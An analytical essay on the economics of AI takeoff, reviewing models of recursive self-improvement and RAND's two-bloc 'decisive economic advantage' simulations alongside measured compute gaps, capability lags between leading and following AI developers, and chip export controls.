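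*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, published in September 2026, splits the test for today's partly automated research into three factors: the returns to research, the extra research effort that a more capable AI provides, and the extra capability that better algorithms provide. If their product is above 1, AI progress can accelerate even if the number of researchers and the supply of compute stop growing.

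The paper measures capability with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, which combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. By its calibration, progress becomes self-sustaining if each additional point on the index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest that each point has added about 9% since coding agents launched. The feedback from AI capability to AI research is therefore about 60% as strong as self-sustaining progress requires, and according to the paper there is ample evidence that it has been getting stronger.

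The comparison deserves only modest confidence because it relies on reported speed-ups and the 15% threshold depends on *r*. If *r* were two-thirds higher than the calibration assumes, the threshold would fall to about 9% and the loop would already be strong enough. AI companies could narrow the range by publishing how fast their algorithms improve and how they divide research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. There is no public data on how much they spend running AI researchers.

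Rapid progress cannot replace such data. Burtsev points out that a project with a lot of compute and staff can improve quickly without its gains amplifying, while a project that has just passed the threshold for amplification may look the same as before. A follower watching the leader's benchmark scores could therefore miss the start of a software takeoff, or mistake a large purchase of chips for one.

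Even a loop above the threshold might speed up progress only temporarily. AI helps most with improvements that take little compute to check, such as making code run faster on a chip. If that code already runs at half of the chip's maximum speed, AI can at most double its speed. Similarly, if training has two steps that use equal amounts of compute, and AI cuts the compute for one of them by a factor of 100, the total falls by only about half, and further improvements to that step hardly matter.

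*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* also allows for an acceleration limited to narrow skills. AI might become superhuman at optimising algorithms without improving as quickly at work that needs scarce data or is hard to check. The leader's software could then pull far ahead on the measures that AI companies optimise but have a much smaller lead in the tasks that make up most of the economy. Davidson's definition of takeoff covers all cognitive tasks, so the lead in this wider set of tasks is the relevant one.

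## When a lead becomes self-reinforcing: RAND's two-bloc model

Better AI gives a leader an advantage in the wider economy only if the economy uses it. *Decisive Economic Advantage* (Sytsma, 2026), a RAND report, models how this use could in turn produce better AI and pay for more hardware. The model has two blocs, a leader and a follower, each of which can be one country or several. It tracks the gaps between them in the quality of their technology, how widely they deploy AI, and their hardware capacity.

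Hardware capacity here means the chips, data centres and energy a bloc has for running AI across its economy. It limits deployment and is not training compute. The model doesn't include the compute gap *R*, so a lead in training compute could enter only indirectly, as one reason the leader starts with better technology.

Sytsma calls a lead a *decisive economic advantage* if it widens by itself and the follower can't restore the balance soon enough to matter. The term adapts Bostrom's decisive strategic advantage, but describes an economic position rather than the power to coerce. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* had already argued that a country might get that far ahead without acting aggressively or breaking international norms. Sytsma also cites Kokotajlo's 2019 argument about gradual takeoffs, but not Kokotajlo's later correction of it.

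### The three gap equations

Output per person in each bloc depends on capital, technology quality and labour, where labour is the sum of human and AI work. Sytsma assumes that AI can replace people in any task. If one AI worker does as much as one person, a leader with nine AI workers per person has ten units of labour per person, five times as much as the two units of a follower with one AI worker per person.

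Each gap is the natural logarithm of the leader's level divided by the follower's. A gap of 0 means the blocs are equal, 0.7 means the leader has twice as much, and 4.6 means it has 100 times as much. Write *x* for the technology gap, *z* for the deployment gap, *h* for the hardware gap and *y* for the income gap. Then

*yearly change in x = φ + λx × x + β × min(z, h)*

*yearly change in z = ξ + ρ × x + λz × z − τ × max(z − h, 0)*

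*yearly change in h = ψ + μ × y + λh × h*

| Parameter | What it does | Range in the simulations |
|---|---|---|
| φ, ξ, ψ | Give the leader a temporary head start in technology, deployment and hardware | 0 to 1 |
| λx | Shrinks a technology gap if negative, as the follower catches up; widens it if positive, as AI improves AI | −0.30 to 0.50 |
| λz | Shrinks a deployment gap, as the follower adopts AI too | −0.36 to −0.09 |
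| λh | Shrinks a hardware gap, as the follower builds capacity | −0.37 to −0.10 |
| β | Turns wider deployment into better technology, through learning from use | 0 to 1 |
| ρ | Turns better technology into wider deployment | 0 to 1 |
| τ | Slows deployment that has outrun the hardware | 0.1 to 0.9 |
| μ | Turns higher income into more hardware | 0.003 to 0.1 |

If nothing else acts on the technology gap, a *λx* of −0.14 halves it in about five years. With the term min(*z*, *h*), the leader learns only from AI it actually runs. Hardware is "slack" when the deployment gap is smaller than the hardware gap and "binds" when the deployment gap is larger, in which case the hardware gap replaces the deployment gap in both learning and income.

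This way of writing the limit is a rough simplification. A real bloc can't deploy more AI than its own hardware can run, but the equations instead limit the gap in AI use between the blocs according to the gap in their hardware, *h*. If both blocs had twice the hardware they needed, *h* would be zero, and the model would still stop the leader from using more AI than the follower. The simplification matters because the results depend heavily on hardware limits.

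Capital investment determines how fast the other gaps affect income. If capital adjusts quickly, the income gap is *x* + *z*, or *x* + *h* when hardware is the binding constraint. If it adjusts slowly, only 70% of that gap appears at first. With capital wearing out at 10% a year, half of the remaining adjustment takes about ten years.

### The conditions for a lead to feed itself

The head start is temporary, so what happens later depends on the equations without *φ*, *ξ* and *ψ*. With slack hardware, two of them are left:

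*yearly change in x = λx × x + β × z*

*yearly change in z = ρ × x + λz × z*

Suppose both gaps grow at the same steady rate *s*, which is negative if they shrink. The yearly changes are then *s* × *x* and *s* × *z*, so (*s* − *λx*) × *x* = *β* × *z* and (*s* − *λz*) × *z* = *ρ* × *x*. Multiplying the two equations together removes *x* and *z*:

*(s − λx) × (s − λz) = βρ*

This is a quadratic equation in *s*. Its two solutions add up to *λx* + *λz*, and their product is *λxλz* − *βρ*. Both solutions are negative, so that any lead dies away, only if

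*λx + λz < 0* and *λxλz > βρ*

The first condition fails if AI improves itself faster than deployment gaps close. The second can fail even when each gap would shrink on its own. A technology gap of 1 sustains a deployment gap of *ρ*/|*λz*|, which in turn sustains a technology gap of *βρ*/(*λxλz*). If that last value is more than 1, the lead grows. Sytsma calls this the development flywheel.

With binding hardware, the technology gap depends on *h* instead of *z*, and *h* depends on the income gap *x* + *h*. The same steps give

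*λx + λh + μ < 0* and *λx(λh + μ) > βμ*

When the second condition fails, the leader spends its extra income on hardware that runs more AI. The experience of running it improves the technology, which raises income again. Sytsma calls this the hardware-reinvestment loop.

A hardware limit usually makes a lead more stable, because it replaces *ρ*, which can be as high as 1, with *μ*, which is at most 0.1 in the simulations. The limit protects the leader only if the leader reinvests enough. Slow capital markets delay the income gap but can't stop an unstable flywheel.

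### Four stylised futures

Sytsma illustrates the model with four sets of parameters. In the *scaling wall*, leads fade quickly. In the *stable gap*, the leader stays moderately ahead. In the *development flywheel*, gaps would close fast by themselves, but learning from deployment is very strong. In the *intelligence explosion*, *λx* is positive. The table applies the tests to each set. The last column is calculated from the equations and refers to the logarithmic gap, so a doubling turns a fivefold lead into a 25-fold one.

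| Archetype | Slack hardware: *λxλz* and *βρ* | Binding hardware: *λx(λh + μ)* and *βμ* | What the gap does in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaling wall | 0.0625 and 0.005: stable | 0.06 and 0.0005: stable | Halves every 3 years |
| Stable gap | 0.0225 and 0.08: unstable | 0.015 and 0.01: stable | Halves every 32 years |
| Development flywheel | 0.04 and 0.81: unstable | 0.02 and 0.09: unstable | Doubles every 4.5 years |
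| Intelligence explosion | −0.01 and 0.01: unstable | 0.005 and 0.015: unstable | Doubles every 5 years |

The stable gap fails the test for slack hardware, so its stability must come from the hardware limit. That limit does bind, because with these parameters and slack hardware, the deployment gap would settle at more than three times the hardware gap. The lead then shrinks so slowly that it would still look permanent after 20 years. A small increase in *μ*, from the archetype's 0.05 to above about 0.064, would make the lead grow instead.

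Hardware also limits the flywheel archetype. Without this constraint, its gap would double every year. Hardware slows the doubling to every four and a half years, and from then on the reinvestment loop sustains the growth. The intelligence explosion grows at roughly the same pace, and the two archetypes produce similar income gaps in Sytsma's simulations. However, the intelligence explosion's *μ* is 0.15, which is outside the range that the main simulations use.

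### How often the lead explodes

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, drawing each parameter independently from its range, with every value equally likely. The head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months and then faded. The strongest head start, a value of 1 for two years, made the leader about seven times as good in each of the three dimensions. Half of the simulations used fast capital and half used slow capital.

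The main outcome is whether the leader's income reaches 100 times the follower's within 20 years. Starting from equality, the leader's income would have to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster. Sytsma points out that at that ratio, if both blocs invested a tenth of their income in hardware, the leader would spend ten times the follower's entire annual output on hardware each year. But the equations use income per person, so this comparison holds only if the blocs have equal populations. If the follower has four times as many people, the gap in total output is only 25-fold.

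| Head start | Lead dies away | 100-fold gap, fast capital | 100-fold gap, slow capital |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 20–24% | 46% | 39% |
| 6 months | 20–22% | 53% | 45% |
| 12 months | 20–21% | 57% | 46% |
| 24 months | 20–22% | 62% | 58% |

A longer head start makes an extreme gap more likely but hardly changes how often the lead fades, because the stability conditions don't depend on the head start. The remaining runs, 28% on average, count as divergent even though the gap doesn't reach 100-fold. In these runs, the leader is on average only about 30% richer than the follower at year 20, which few people would call decisive.

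Of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap, 1,942 had a positive *λx*. Of the other 82, the reinvestment loop produced 80 and the flywheel alone produced two. Pure flywheels are rare because expanding deployment soon runs into a hardware limit, as it does in the archetype. Sytsma counts every run with a positive *λx* as an intelligence explosion, even if the other loops also contributed, so these numbers understate how often those loops contributed.

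The two kinds of divergence also differ in speed. In a short article also called *Decisive Economic Advantage*, Sytsma gives a median of about 10 years to reach a 100-fold gap when *λx* is positive, though the fastest runs take three. When *λx* is not positive, the median is about 14.5 years.

### Early and late intervention

Sytsma then lets the follower respond once the leader is five times as rich. One response, "full-stack denial", represents measures such as tight controls on advanced chips and on supply chains. Its medium version cuts *β* and *μ* by a fifth, raises *τ* by two-fifths, and subtracts 0.04 from *λx* and 0.02 from *λh*. The other, "ecosystem containment", represents standards and purchasing rules that keep the leader's AI out of other markets. Its medium version cuts *β* by a tenth and *ρ* by a fifth, and subtracts 0.02 from *λz*. For both responses, the changes are half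 as large in the weak version and one and a half times as large in the strong version. The table shows how many of the runs that would have reached a 100-fold gap no longer do so by year 20.

| Response | *λx* above 0 | *λx* below 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial, weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| Full-stack denial, medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| Full-stack denial, strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment, weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
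| Ecosystem containment, medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| Ecosystem containment, strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

Even where the response fails, it delays the 100-fold gap. With strong denial, the average delay is 1.3 years if *λx* is positive and 6.9 years if it is negative. The right-hand column is based on only about 80 runs, so small differences in it mean little.

Sytsma concludes that intelligence explosions mostly resist intervention once they are under way, but this depends on how much the policies change *λx*. Strong denial subtracts 0.06 from *λx*, which can be as high as 0.5, so it can turn *λx* negative in only 12% of its positive range. A policy that stopped the leader from using AI to improve AI would subtract much more. The simulations show that a small reduction in *λx* has a small effect, but they do not establish whether a larger reduction is possible.

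He also concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. When *λx* is positive, strong denial prevents about 25% of 100-fold gaps if the follower acts early, about twice as many as if it waits for a fivefold gap. The evidence for acting early is weaker when *λx* is negative, because strong denial works about equally well across the earlier starting points. If the follower waits for a fivefold gap, strong denial still prevents 93% of 100-fold gaps while weak denial prevents only 30%, so a follower facing a reinvestment loop has reason to care about strength as well as speed.

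The advantage of acting early comes largely from the 100-fold threshold and the 20-year limit. Apart from the switch between slack and binding hardware, the equations are linear, so a policy that makes a small lead shrink would make a large one shrink too. If the policy only slows the growth, an early start gives it longer to work. For example, if the logarithmic gap grows 20% a year and a policy cuts this to 15%, the policy delays the 100-fold gap by 1.8 years if the follower acts at a fivefold gap and by 3.2 years if it acts at a twofold gap. A leader may also become harder to restrain as it gets richer, which would be a better reason to act early, but the model doesn't include this.

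### How much the chosen ranges decide

Almost every run with an extreme gap has a positive *λx*, so the upper end of its range matters a great deal. No historical precedent exists for it. Sytsma calculates it from

*λx = θ × s × (m − 1) × 1.4*

where 1.4 is the yearly growth rate of software that doubles every six months and *m* is the speed-up from automating AI research. Both come from Eth and Davidson, and Sytsma sets *m* to 4. The other two numbers are assumptions. He takes half of software progress to matter for technology quality (*s* = 0.5) and a quarter of the speed-up to remain out of the follower's reach (*θ* = 0.25). The result is 0.53, which he rounds down to 0.5.

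Sytsma gives no evidence specific to *θ*. He supports his assumptions by citing Hernandez and Brown's *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) for the claim that algorithms account for 40 to 60% of AI progress. That share is a different quantity from *s* or *θ*, and it varies with the comparison. Hernandez and Brown found that training an image classifier to the level of AlexNet, a 2012 model, took 44 times less compute by 2019. Hardware improved 11-fold over the same period at the traditional rate of Moore's law, so algorithms account for about 61% of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale.

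But developers also spent far more on training. The compute used in the largest runs grew 300,000-fold between 2012 and 2018, and the paper estimates that their effective compute grew 7.5 million-fold. Better algorithms account for the remaining factor of 25, or about 20% of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Setting *s* to 0.2 would lower the top of the range for *λx* from 0.5 to 0.21.

A more basic problem is that the formula calculates how fast the gap grows, but the model multiplies *λx* by the size of the gap. Suppose the leader starts with a technology gap of 0.25, which makes it 28% better. If its technology grows faster than the follower's by a steady 0.5 a year, the gap is about 10 after 20 years, or some 28,000-fold. If *λx* is 0.5 instead, the gap is about 5,500, a ratio with more than 2,000 digits. The time to reach a 100-fold lead differs less, at nine years in the first case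 and six in the second. Still, the steady extra growth would end once the follower automated its own research, whereas a positive *λx* keeps widening the gap indefinitely.

The ranges for *β* and *ρ* have even less evidence behind them. Sytsma says that nobody has evidence for either parameter and lets both run from 0 to 1. If *λz* is −0.225, the middle of its range, and *λx* is −0.15, halfway through the negative part of its range, their product is 0.034. With slack hardware, a case is unstable when the product of *β* and *ρ* exceeds that number, which happens in about 85% of random draws. If *β* and *ρ* ran from 0 to 0.3 instead, only about 26% of draws would be unstable.

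One can closely estimate the share of stable runs, in which the lead dies away, from the parameter ranges alone. *λx* is positive in 62.5% of draws, and those are all unstable. About 53% of the rest pass the test for binding hardware, so about 20% of all runs should be stable. The simulations found 20 to 24%. If the upper limit of the range for *λx* were 0.21, the stable share would be about 31%, and if it were zero, the share would be 53%. Sytsma checked that other choices, such as the 100-fold threshold and capital's share of output, hardly affect the results, but those checks don't test the ranges for *λx*, *β* and *ρ*.

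The overall percentages are therefore not probabilities, and Sytsma doesn't present them as forecasts. His short article nevertheless cites the 40 to 60% of runs with a 100-fold gap as evidence that "decisive dynamics do not require exceptional assumptions". That seems too strong, because in 96% of those runs, a technology lead is assumed to feed its own growth. Splitting the runs by the sign of *λx* is more informative. Roughly 78% of runs with a positive *λx* reach a 100-fold gap, compared with about 5% of those with a negative *λx*. The model is therefore good evidence that an extreme economic lead would depend mainly on self-improving AI, but weak evidence that such a lead is likely.

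### Catch-up, trade and other omissions

The model's most important omission is probably that catching up may get easier as the gap grows, because a follower that is far behind has more to copy. Sytsma acknowledges this in a footnote and expects that including it would make divergence less common and make the gap level off at a very large but finite size instead of growing forever.

But the gap need not be very large. Suppose a gap *g* grows at a yearly rate of 0.2 − 0.05 × *g*. It stops growing at *g* = 4, when the leader has 55 times as much as the follower. If catch-up strengthens twice as fast, with 0.1 in place of 0.05, the gap stops at 2, or about sevenfold. Kokotajlo points out that people still spy at human speed, which is a reason to doubt that catch-up would strengthen this much. Nobody has measured how much catch-up strengthens as the gap grows, and the model's most extreme results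 depend on it.

The model also leaves out other countries and trade between the two blocs. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* points out that the United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could form a trading bloc three times as large. If larger economies grow faster, that bloc would outgrow the United States. Such an alliance would change which bloc leads in RAND's model, but the model can't include it because the two sides are fixed at the start.

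The model probably makes income gaps appear too quickly because it assumes that AI can do every human task. In an appendix, Sytsma instead treats AI as an imperfect substitute for human labour. Suppose AI supplies nine times as much labour as people do. Ten per cent more AI then raises total labour by about 9% if the two are perfect substitutes, but by only about 7.5% if the elasticity of substitution is 2. Imperfect substitution therefore weakens the feedback loops that run through deployment, particularly while AI is a small part of the workforce, though Sytsma finds that a decisive advantage remains possible. The model also assumes that AI does what its operators want and that neither bloc loses control of it.

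Finally, the model has no absolute growth rates, so we have to assume one to convert a gap into a lag in years. A follower whose income grows 30% a year needs almost 18 years to reach the current income of a leader 100 times as rich, while a follower whose income doubles every year needs less than seven.

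## Compute gaps and lags measured so far

The models take the compute gap and the rate of progress as inputs. For followers with roughly a tenth of the leaders' compute, the lag formula predicts a lag of 11 months, but the measured lag is about three to eight months on most tests.

### Spending, chips and training runs

The familiar tenfold gap compares companies' spending on compute. Epoch AI reported in April 2026 that Anthropic had spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (now called Z.ai) combined. Of those two, the one that spent less therefore spent under a twentieth of what Anthropic did. OpenAI outspent the pair by even more.

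The ratio between national totals is smaller. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reports that 72% of the world's AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China. These shares cover all AI chips, including those used to serve customers.

The lag formula needs the compute of single training runs, which Epoch AI estimates for some models. The table shows the three kinds of gap, along with one comparison of data centres. The ratios for training runs are calculated from Epoch AI's estimates.

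| What is compared | Leader and follower | Ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Company spending on compute, 2025 | Anthropic; MiniMax and Zhipu combined | over 10 |
| National stock of AI compute since 2022 | United States; China | about 7 |
| Single data centre, November 2026 | SpaceX's Colossus 2; Huawei's Horinger | about 14 |
| Training run | OpenAI's GPT-5; Alibaba's Qwen3-Max | about 4 |
| Training run | OpenAI's GPT-5; Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | about 11 |
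| Training run | OpenAI's GPT-5; DeepSeek-V3.2 | about 16 |
| Training run | xAI's Grok 4; Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 | about 86 |

The last row is a poor guide to the gap between leading and following projects. Grok 4 used far more compute than GPT-5 but scored lower on Epoch AI's Capabilities Index, and Kimi K2.5 roughly matched Grok 4's score six months later. GPT-5 is a better comparison, and it used 11 to 16 times as much compute as the open-weight models. But the compute figures for GPT-5, Grok 4 and Qwen3-Max are speculative. The two open models also came out four to six months after GPT-5, and the leaders may have been training with more compute by then.

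Epoch AI thinks the training-compute gap between American and Chinese models has grown, though not dramatically. It guesses that the gap in total compute has hardly changed, but doesn't have enough data on total budgets to be sure.

### How far behind followers are

In the first five months of 2026, the best open-weight models were an average of four months behind the best closed ones on the Capabilities Index. For each day, Epoch AI took the best open model and found the last date on which the closed leader was not significantly better. To allow for uncertainty in the scores, it refitted the index many times on resampled benchmark results, and counted the closed leader as not significantly better if the open model scored higher in at least 5% of the refits. Requiring the open model to score higher outright raises the lag to six months.

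The average difference in score was eight points, about the same as between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. OpenAI released those models more than eight months apart, so this difference suggests a lag longer than four months.

Lags are hard to measure partly because developers release models in steps. scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, describes three ways to handle this: compare the follower with the next leading model above it, with the one below it, or with a smooth line through the leaders' scores. For Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026 with a score of 151.6, the lag is five months behind Google's Gemini 3 Pro (153.5), more than eight months behind the previous leader, GPT-5 (150.0), and just under seven months behind a straight line between the two. scaling01 prefers smooth lines, which seems right for a takeoff model with one follower and one growth rate.

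Epoch AI estimates that Chinese models were seven months behind American ones on average between 2023 and roughly the end of 2025, with a range of 4 to 14 months. The longest lag ended in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4. Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models gives a shorter lag of about three months over nearly the same period. The two lags differ, even though most leading Chinese models are open, because the country comparison uses a stricter test, treating models as equal only if they are within one index point, and because Meta's Llama models count as open without being Chinese.

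In *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, published in July 2026, the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) estimates that leading open-weight models lag the frontier by four to seven months on cyber tasks, down from six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025. AISI gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks in areas such as finding and exploiting software flaws. It also tested them on attacks against simulated networks, including a 32-step attack on a corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours.

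The American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), combines tests from several fields. Its model gives each AI system *i* an ability *θᵢ* and each task *j* a difficulty *δⱼ*, so that

*chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−(θᵢ − δⱼ)))*

CAISI fits these numbers to the results and finds when American models reached the follower's ability. By this measure, DeepSeek V4 Pro, released in April 2026, was about eight months behind. It was 460 points below GPT-5.5 on CAISI's scale, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were about 14 times as high. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, GPT-5.5 would succeed 93% of the time.

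Several groups tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2, released in June 2026, so it can be used to compare methods. These tests include CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) and yaroslavvb's *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026). yaroslavvb looked up when a closed model first reached GLM-5.2's score on the Artificial Analysis index.

| Test | Closed model that GLM-5.2 matched | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Artificial Analysis index (yaroslavvb) | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |
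| Short cyber tasks (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| Cyber tests (CAISI) | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4 months |
| All fields (CAISI) | GPT-5.2 | 6 months |
| Simulated network attack (AISI) | Claude Opus 4.5 | just under 7 months |

A single model can therefore be three or seven months behind, depending on the test. AISI warns that its result applies only to cyber capabilities, and treats the network attacks as weaker evidence because it used only a few of them. It also warns that future open models may not repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April 2026. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came out three months after that jump, and the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* still found it significantly below the newest leading models. In October, Epoch AI put the cyber lag at six to seven months. Its test of furniture assembly from photographs, listed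 in *Open-weight models*, gives a lag of about seven months.

By contrast, Stanford University's 2026 AI Index called the performance gap between American and Chinese models "effectively closed", with Anthropic's best model only 2.7% ahead in March 2026, as Business Today (2026) reported. That figure is a difference in performance rather than a lag, and such differences can almost vanish on easy tests. On three mathematics competitions in CAISI's tests, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 96–97% and GPT-5.5 scored 96–100%. On PortBench, where a model must rewrite a program in another language, V4 Pro scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%.

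### The growth rate that these numbers imply

If two projects grow at the same rate, the lag formula can be turned round to give the rate that would produce a measured lag:

*yearly growth factor of effective compute = R^(12 / lag in months)*

A tenfold gap and a four-month lag imply 1,000-fold (10³) growth per year. Some forecasters expect that pace once AI does the research, but no one has measured growth that fast over the past few years. The next table shows other combinations.

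| Compute gap | Lag of 4 months | Lag of 6 months | Lag of 8 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27-fold | 9-fold | 5-fold |
| 5 | 125-fold | 25-fold | 11-fold |
| 10 | 1,000-fold | 100-fold | 32-fold |
| 30 | 27,000-fold | 900-fold | 160-fold |

The earlier estimates of actual growth were 13.5-fold a year if algorithms improve threefold a year and 45-fold if they improve tenfold. At 45-fold, a tenfold gap should produce a lag of about seven months, which matches Epoch AI's average lag for Chinese models and is close to CAISI's figure for DeepSeek. So the puzzle is severe only for the shortest lags or the lowest estimates of algorithmic progress.

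The formula is very sensitive to errors in the lag, because the lag appears in an exponent. Changing the lag from four months to six divides the implied growth by ten. Measured lags are therefore a poor way to estimate how fast effective compute is growing, but a fair check on whether a model's predictions are badly wrong.

### Why followers seem closer than their compute suggests

The short lags would be explained if projects differed less in the compute they use for training runs than in their spending, but the evidence for this is mixed. GPT-5 used only about four times as much compute as Qwen3-Max, but with a four-month lag, even that gap implies 85-fold growth a year. For the leading open models, the training gap looks at least as large as the spending gap.

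In theory, a follower could put more of its budget into training, since it can learn from the leader and skip some experiments. Epoch AI looked for this in the accounts of two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai. MiniMax did devote a larger share of its research compute to final training runs, but Z.ai did not, so the evidence is inconclusive.

Copying is a better explanation. If it gives the follower a threefold relative gain (an *m* of 3), a tenfold gap and a six-month lag imply growth of only 11-fold a year. DeepSeek's models are consistent with a large contribution from efficiency and copying. DeepSeek-V3.2 took about 1.3 times the training compute of DeepSeek-V3, released a year earlier, yet scored 13 points higher on the Capabilities Index. Some of that gain came from training the model to reason, which the leaders had done first.

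Test results also understate followers' lag, at least sometimes. On the benchmarks DeepSeek chose for its own report, V4 Pro looked about as capable as models released two months before it. CAISI's estimate of eight months came from tests it had fixed in advance, some of which are not public. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) noted that DeepSeek conceded a lag of about three to six months in its technical paper, which CFR considers broadly consistent with other estimates. Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability was between that of Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found it significantly worse than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench.

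A smaller error in the opposite direction is that AISI probably underestimates open models slightly, because it didn't tune its setup to get the best performance from them.

Finally, leaders sometimes delay or restrict the release of their best models. The Capabilities Index can include only models with enough public test results. If the leaders had each model two months before outsiders could test it, the true lag would be six months instead of four, and the implied growth would be 100-fold instead of 1,000-fold.

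Together, these explanations can easily account for the discrepancy, and some combinations overcorrect for it. For example, adding two months to a six-month lag for delayed releases and allowing for copying with an *m* of 3 implies growth of only sixfold a year, less than half the lowest estimate used here. The data are therefore consistent with the lag formula, but they aren't enough to determine which correction matters most. Copying and test-specific training seem the best supported.

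### Whether the leader's share is growing

*Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025), part of the *AI 2027* scenario, is the most detailed forecast of compute shares. It measures compute in H100-equivalents, each equal to the processing power of one Nvidia H100 chip. Dean expected the world's stock to grow from 10 million in March 2025 to 100 million in December 2027, or 2.25-fold a year. Better chips would provide 1.35-fold annual growth and greater production 1.65-fold.

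Dean also expected the share of that stock used by the leading AI company to grow 1.5-fold a year. Multiplying the two rates gives about 3.4-fold growth a year in the leader's compute. He estimated that OpenAI, his example, had 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2024 and would have 20% three years later.

A follower with a constant share of the world's compute would fall behind the leader by a factor of 1.5 each year. If it started with a tenth of the leader's compute, it would have about a thirty-fourth after three years. If algorithms improve threefold a year for both projects, and training runs grow in line with total compute, the look-back lag rises from 12 months to 18. But Dean expected training runs to take only about 20% of the leader's compute by the end of 2027, with 35% going to experiments and another 20% to generating training data, so much of the leader's advantage would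 be in research.

China is an exception in his forecast. He expected its share of the world's compute to stay at around 12%, but expected the country to combine its scattered projects. If a single project had the full 12%, a leader with 20% would have less than twice as much. Combining them could therefore close more of the gap than several years of buying chips.

Dean's forecast of the world's total stock of compute, 18 million H100-equivalents, seems to have been about right. Epoch AI's median estimate is that smugglers had brought 660,000 H100-equivalents into China by the end of 2025, roughly a third of China's total, which implies that China had about 2 million. If that was a tenth of the world's compute, the world had around 20 million. This check is rough, because the smuggling estimate runs from 290,000 to 1.6 million and the one-tenth share covers a slightly different period.

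Single companies are harder to check. Dean expected xAI to grow from 200,000 H100-equivalents to 1.5 million during 2025. Epoch AI's comparison with Horinger suggests that Colossus 2, the giant data centre of SpaceX (which now owns xAI), had only about 1.2 million in November 2026. Unless the company has a lot of compute elsewhere, it is about a year behind the forecast.

Ownership of AI compute has become more concentrated, as Dean expected. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 63% of the world's total in early 2024 and 71% at the end of 2025. But these companies rent much of it out, so their share doesn't show whether one AI developer is getting further ahead of the others.

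### Export controls and the cost of catching up

American export controls limit the chips that Chinese developers can buy, and China's own production is still small. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026. That figure could fall to around 1% by 2028 unless Huawei can get foreign memory.

AI chips need high-bandwidth memory, which supplies them with data very quickly. Epoch AI expects Nvidia to have 11 times as much of this memory as Huawei in 2028 and to get nine times as much computing out of each gigabyte. Multiplied together, these give Nvidia a 99-fold advantage, which matches the 1%. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of this memory, it would reach only about 11% of Nvidia's output.

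According to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, the data centre at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, which relies on Huawei's chips, has about 81,000 H100-equivalents and cost $6.4 billion, or some $79,000 per H100-equivalent. Dean's worldwide forecast for 2026 was $20,000. The two figures don't cover exactly the same costs, but a difference that large suggests that a dollar spent on Huawei chips buys much less compute. If so, a gap in spending would understate the gap in compute. Epoch AI projects that Horinger will grow 1.7-fold by early 2028, while the world's stock of compute would grow about 2.8-fold over the same 15 months at Dean's rate.

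Chinese developers can get around the controls by renting chips abroad or buying smuggled ones. Epoch AI expects them to keep preferring Western chips for training, partly because the software for Chinese chips is unreliable. A change in policy could matter more than smuggling. CFR, which argues for strict controls, calculates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026 would give China more compute than it could make itself until at least 2028 or 2029.

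An H200 has about the same processing power as an H100, so that sale would raise China's stock from about 2 million to 5 million. If Chinese developers' training runs grew in proportion, their lag would shorten by about four months at 13.5-fold growth. That is more than half of the total seven-month lag, but the reduction would happen only once. Controls that slow the growth of China's compute every year would eventually have a larger effect.

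The lags measured so far don't clearly show this happening. Between 2025 and mid-2026, the open-weight lag rose from three months to four on Epoch AI's index and fell on AISI's cyber tests. The chief executive of Zhipu AI has said that the gap with the United States may be widening. Epoch AI thinks the compute gap is unlikely to narrow much in the next two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of quickly expanding chip production in China. It could even widen, since American companies are building data centres that cost tens of billions of dollars each. Epoch AI and CFR add that American companies may pull ahead by using their own AI for research, which they can do on a larger scale.

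### How many models will be near the largest

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) counts the notable models within a tenfold compute gap of each year's largest training run, which a comparison between the leader and one follower doesn't show. The historical median is three a year. The report's central projection for 2030 is 11, with 3 in a conservative scenario and 56 in an aggressive one.

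The central projection assumes growth continues at its historical rate of 11% a year. In the conservative scenario, disappointing progress stops most developers from paying for bigger training runs. In the aggressive scenario, investors back many developers at once because they expect AI to automate much of the economy. The range is wide because the historical trend is weak.

With 13.5-fold growth, a model at the edge of this group would be about 11 months behind the largest if both used the same algorithms. The 11 models may come from fewer than 11 rivals, since one company can train several. The count also omits unannounced models and includes some that are large but not very good.

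Staying in the group will be expensive. The report assumes that the largest run grows 4.6-fold a year from Grok 4, reaching about 5 × 10²⁹ FLOP at the beginning of 2030. A model would then need about 5 × 10²⁸ FLOP to be within a factor of ten. This is roughly 8,000 times the compute of Kimi K2.5, and Moonshot would have to increase its training compute more than ninefold every year from January 2026 to reach it. The projected largest cluster costs $200 billion, and followers that can't raise money on a similar scale would have to rely on better algorithms or on copying.

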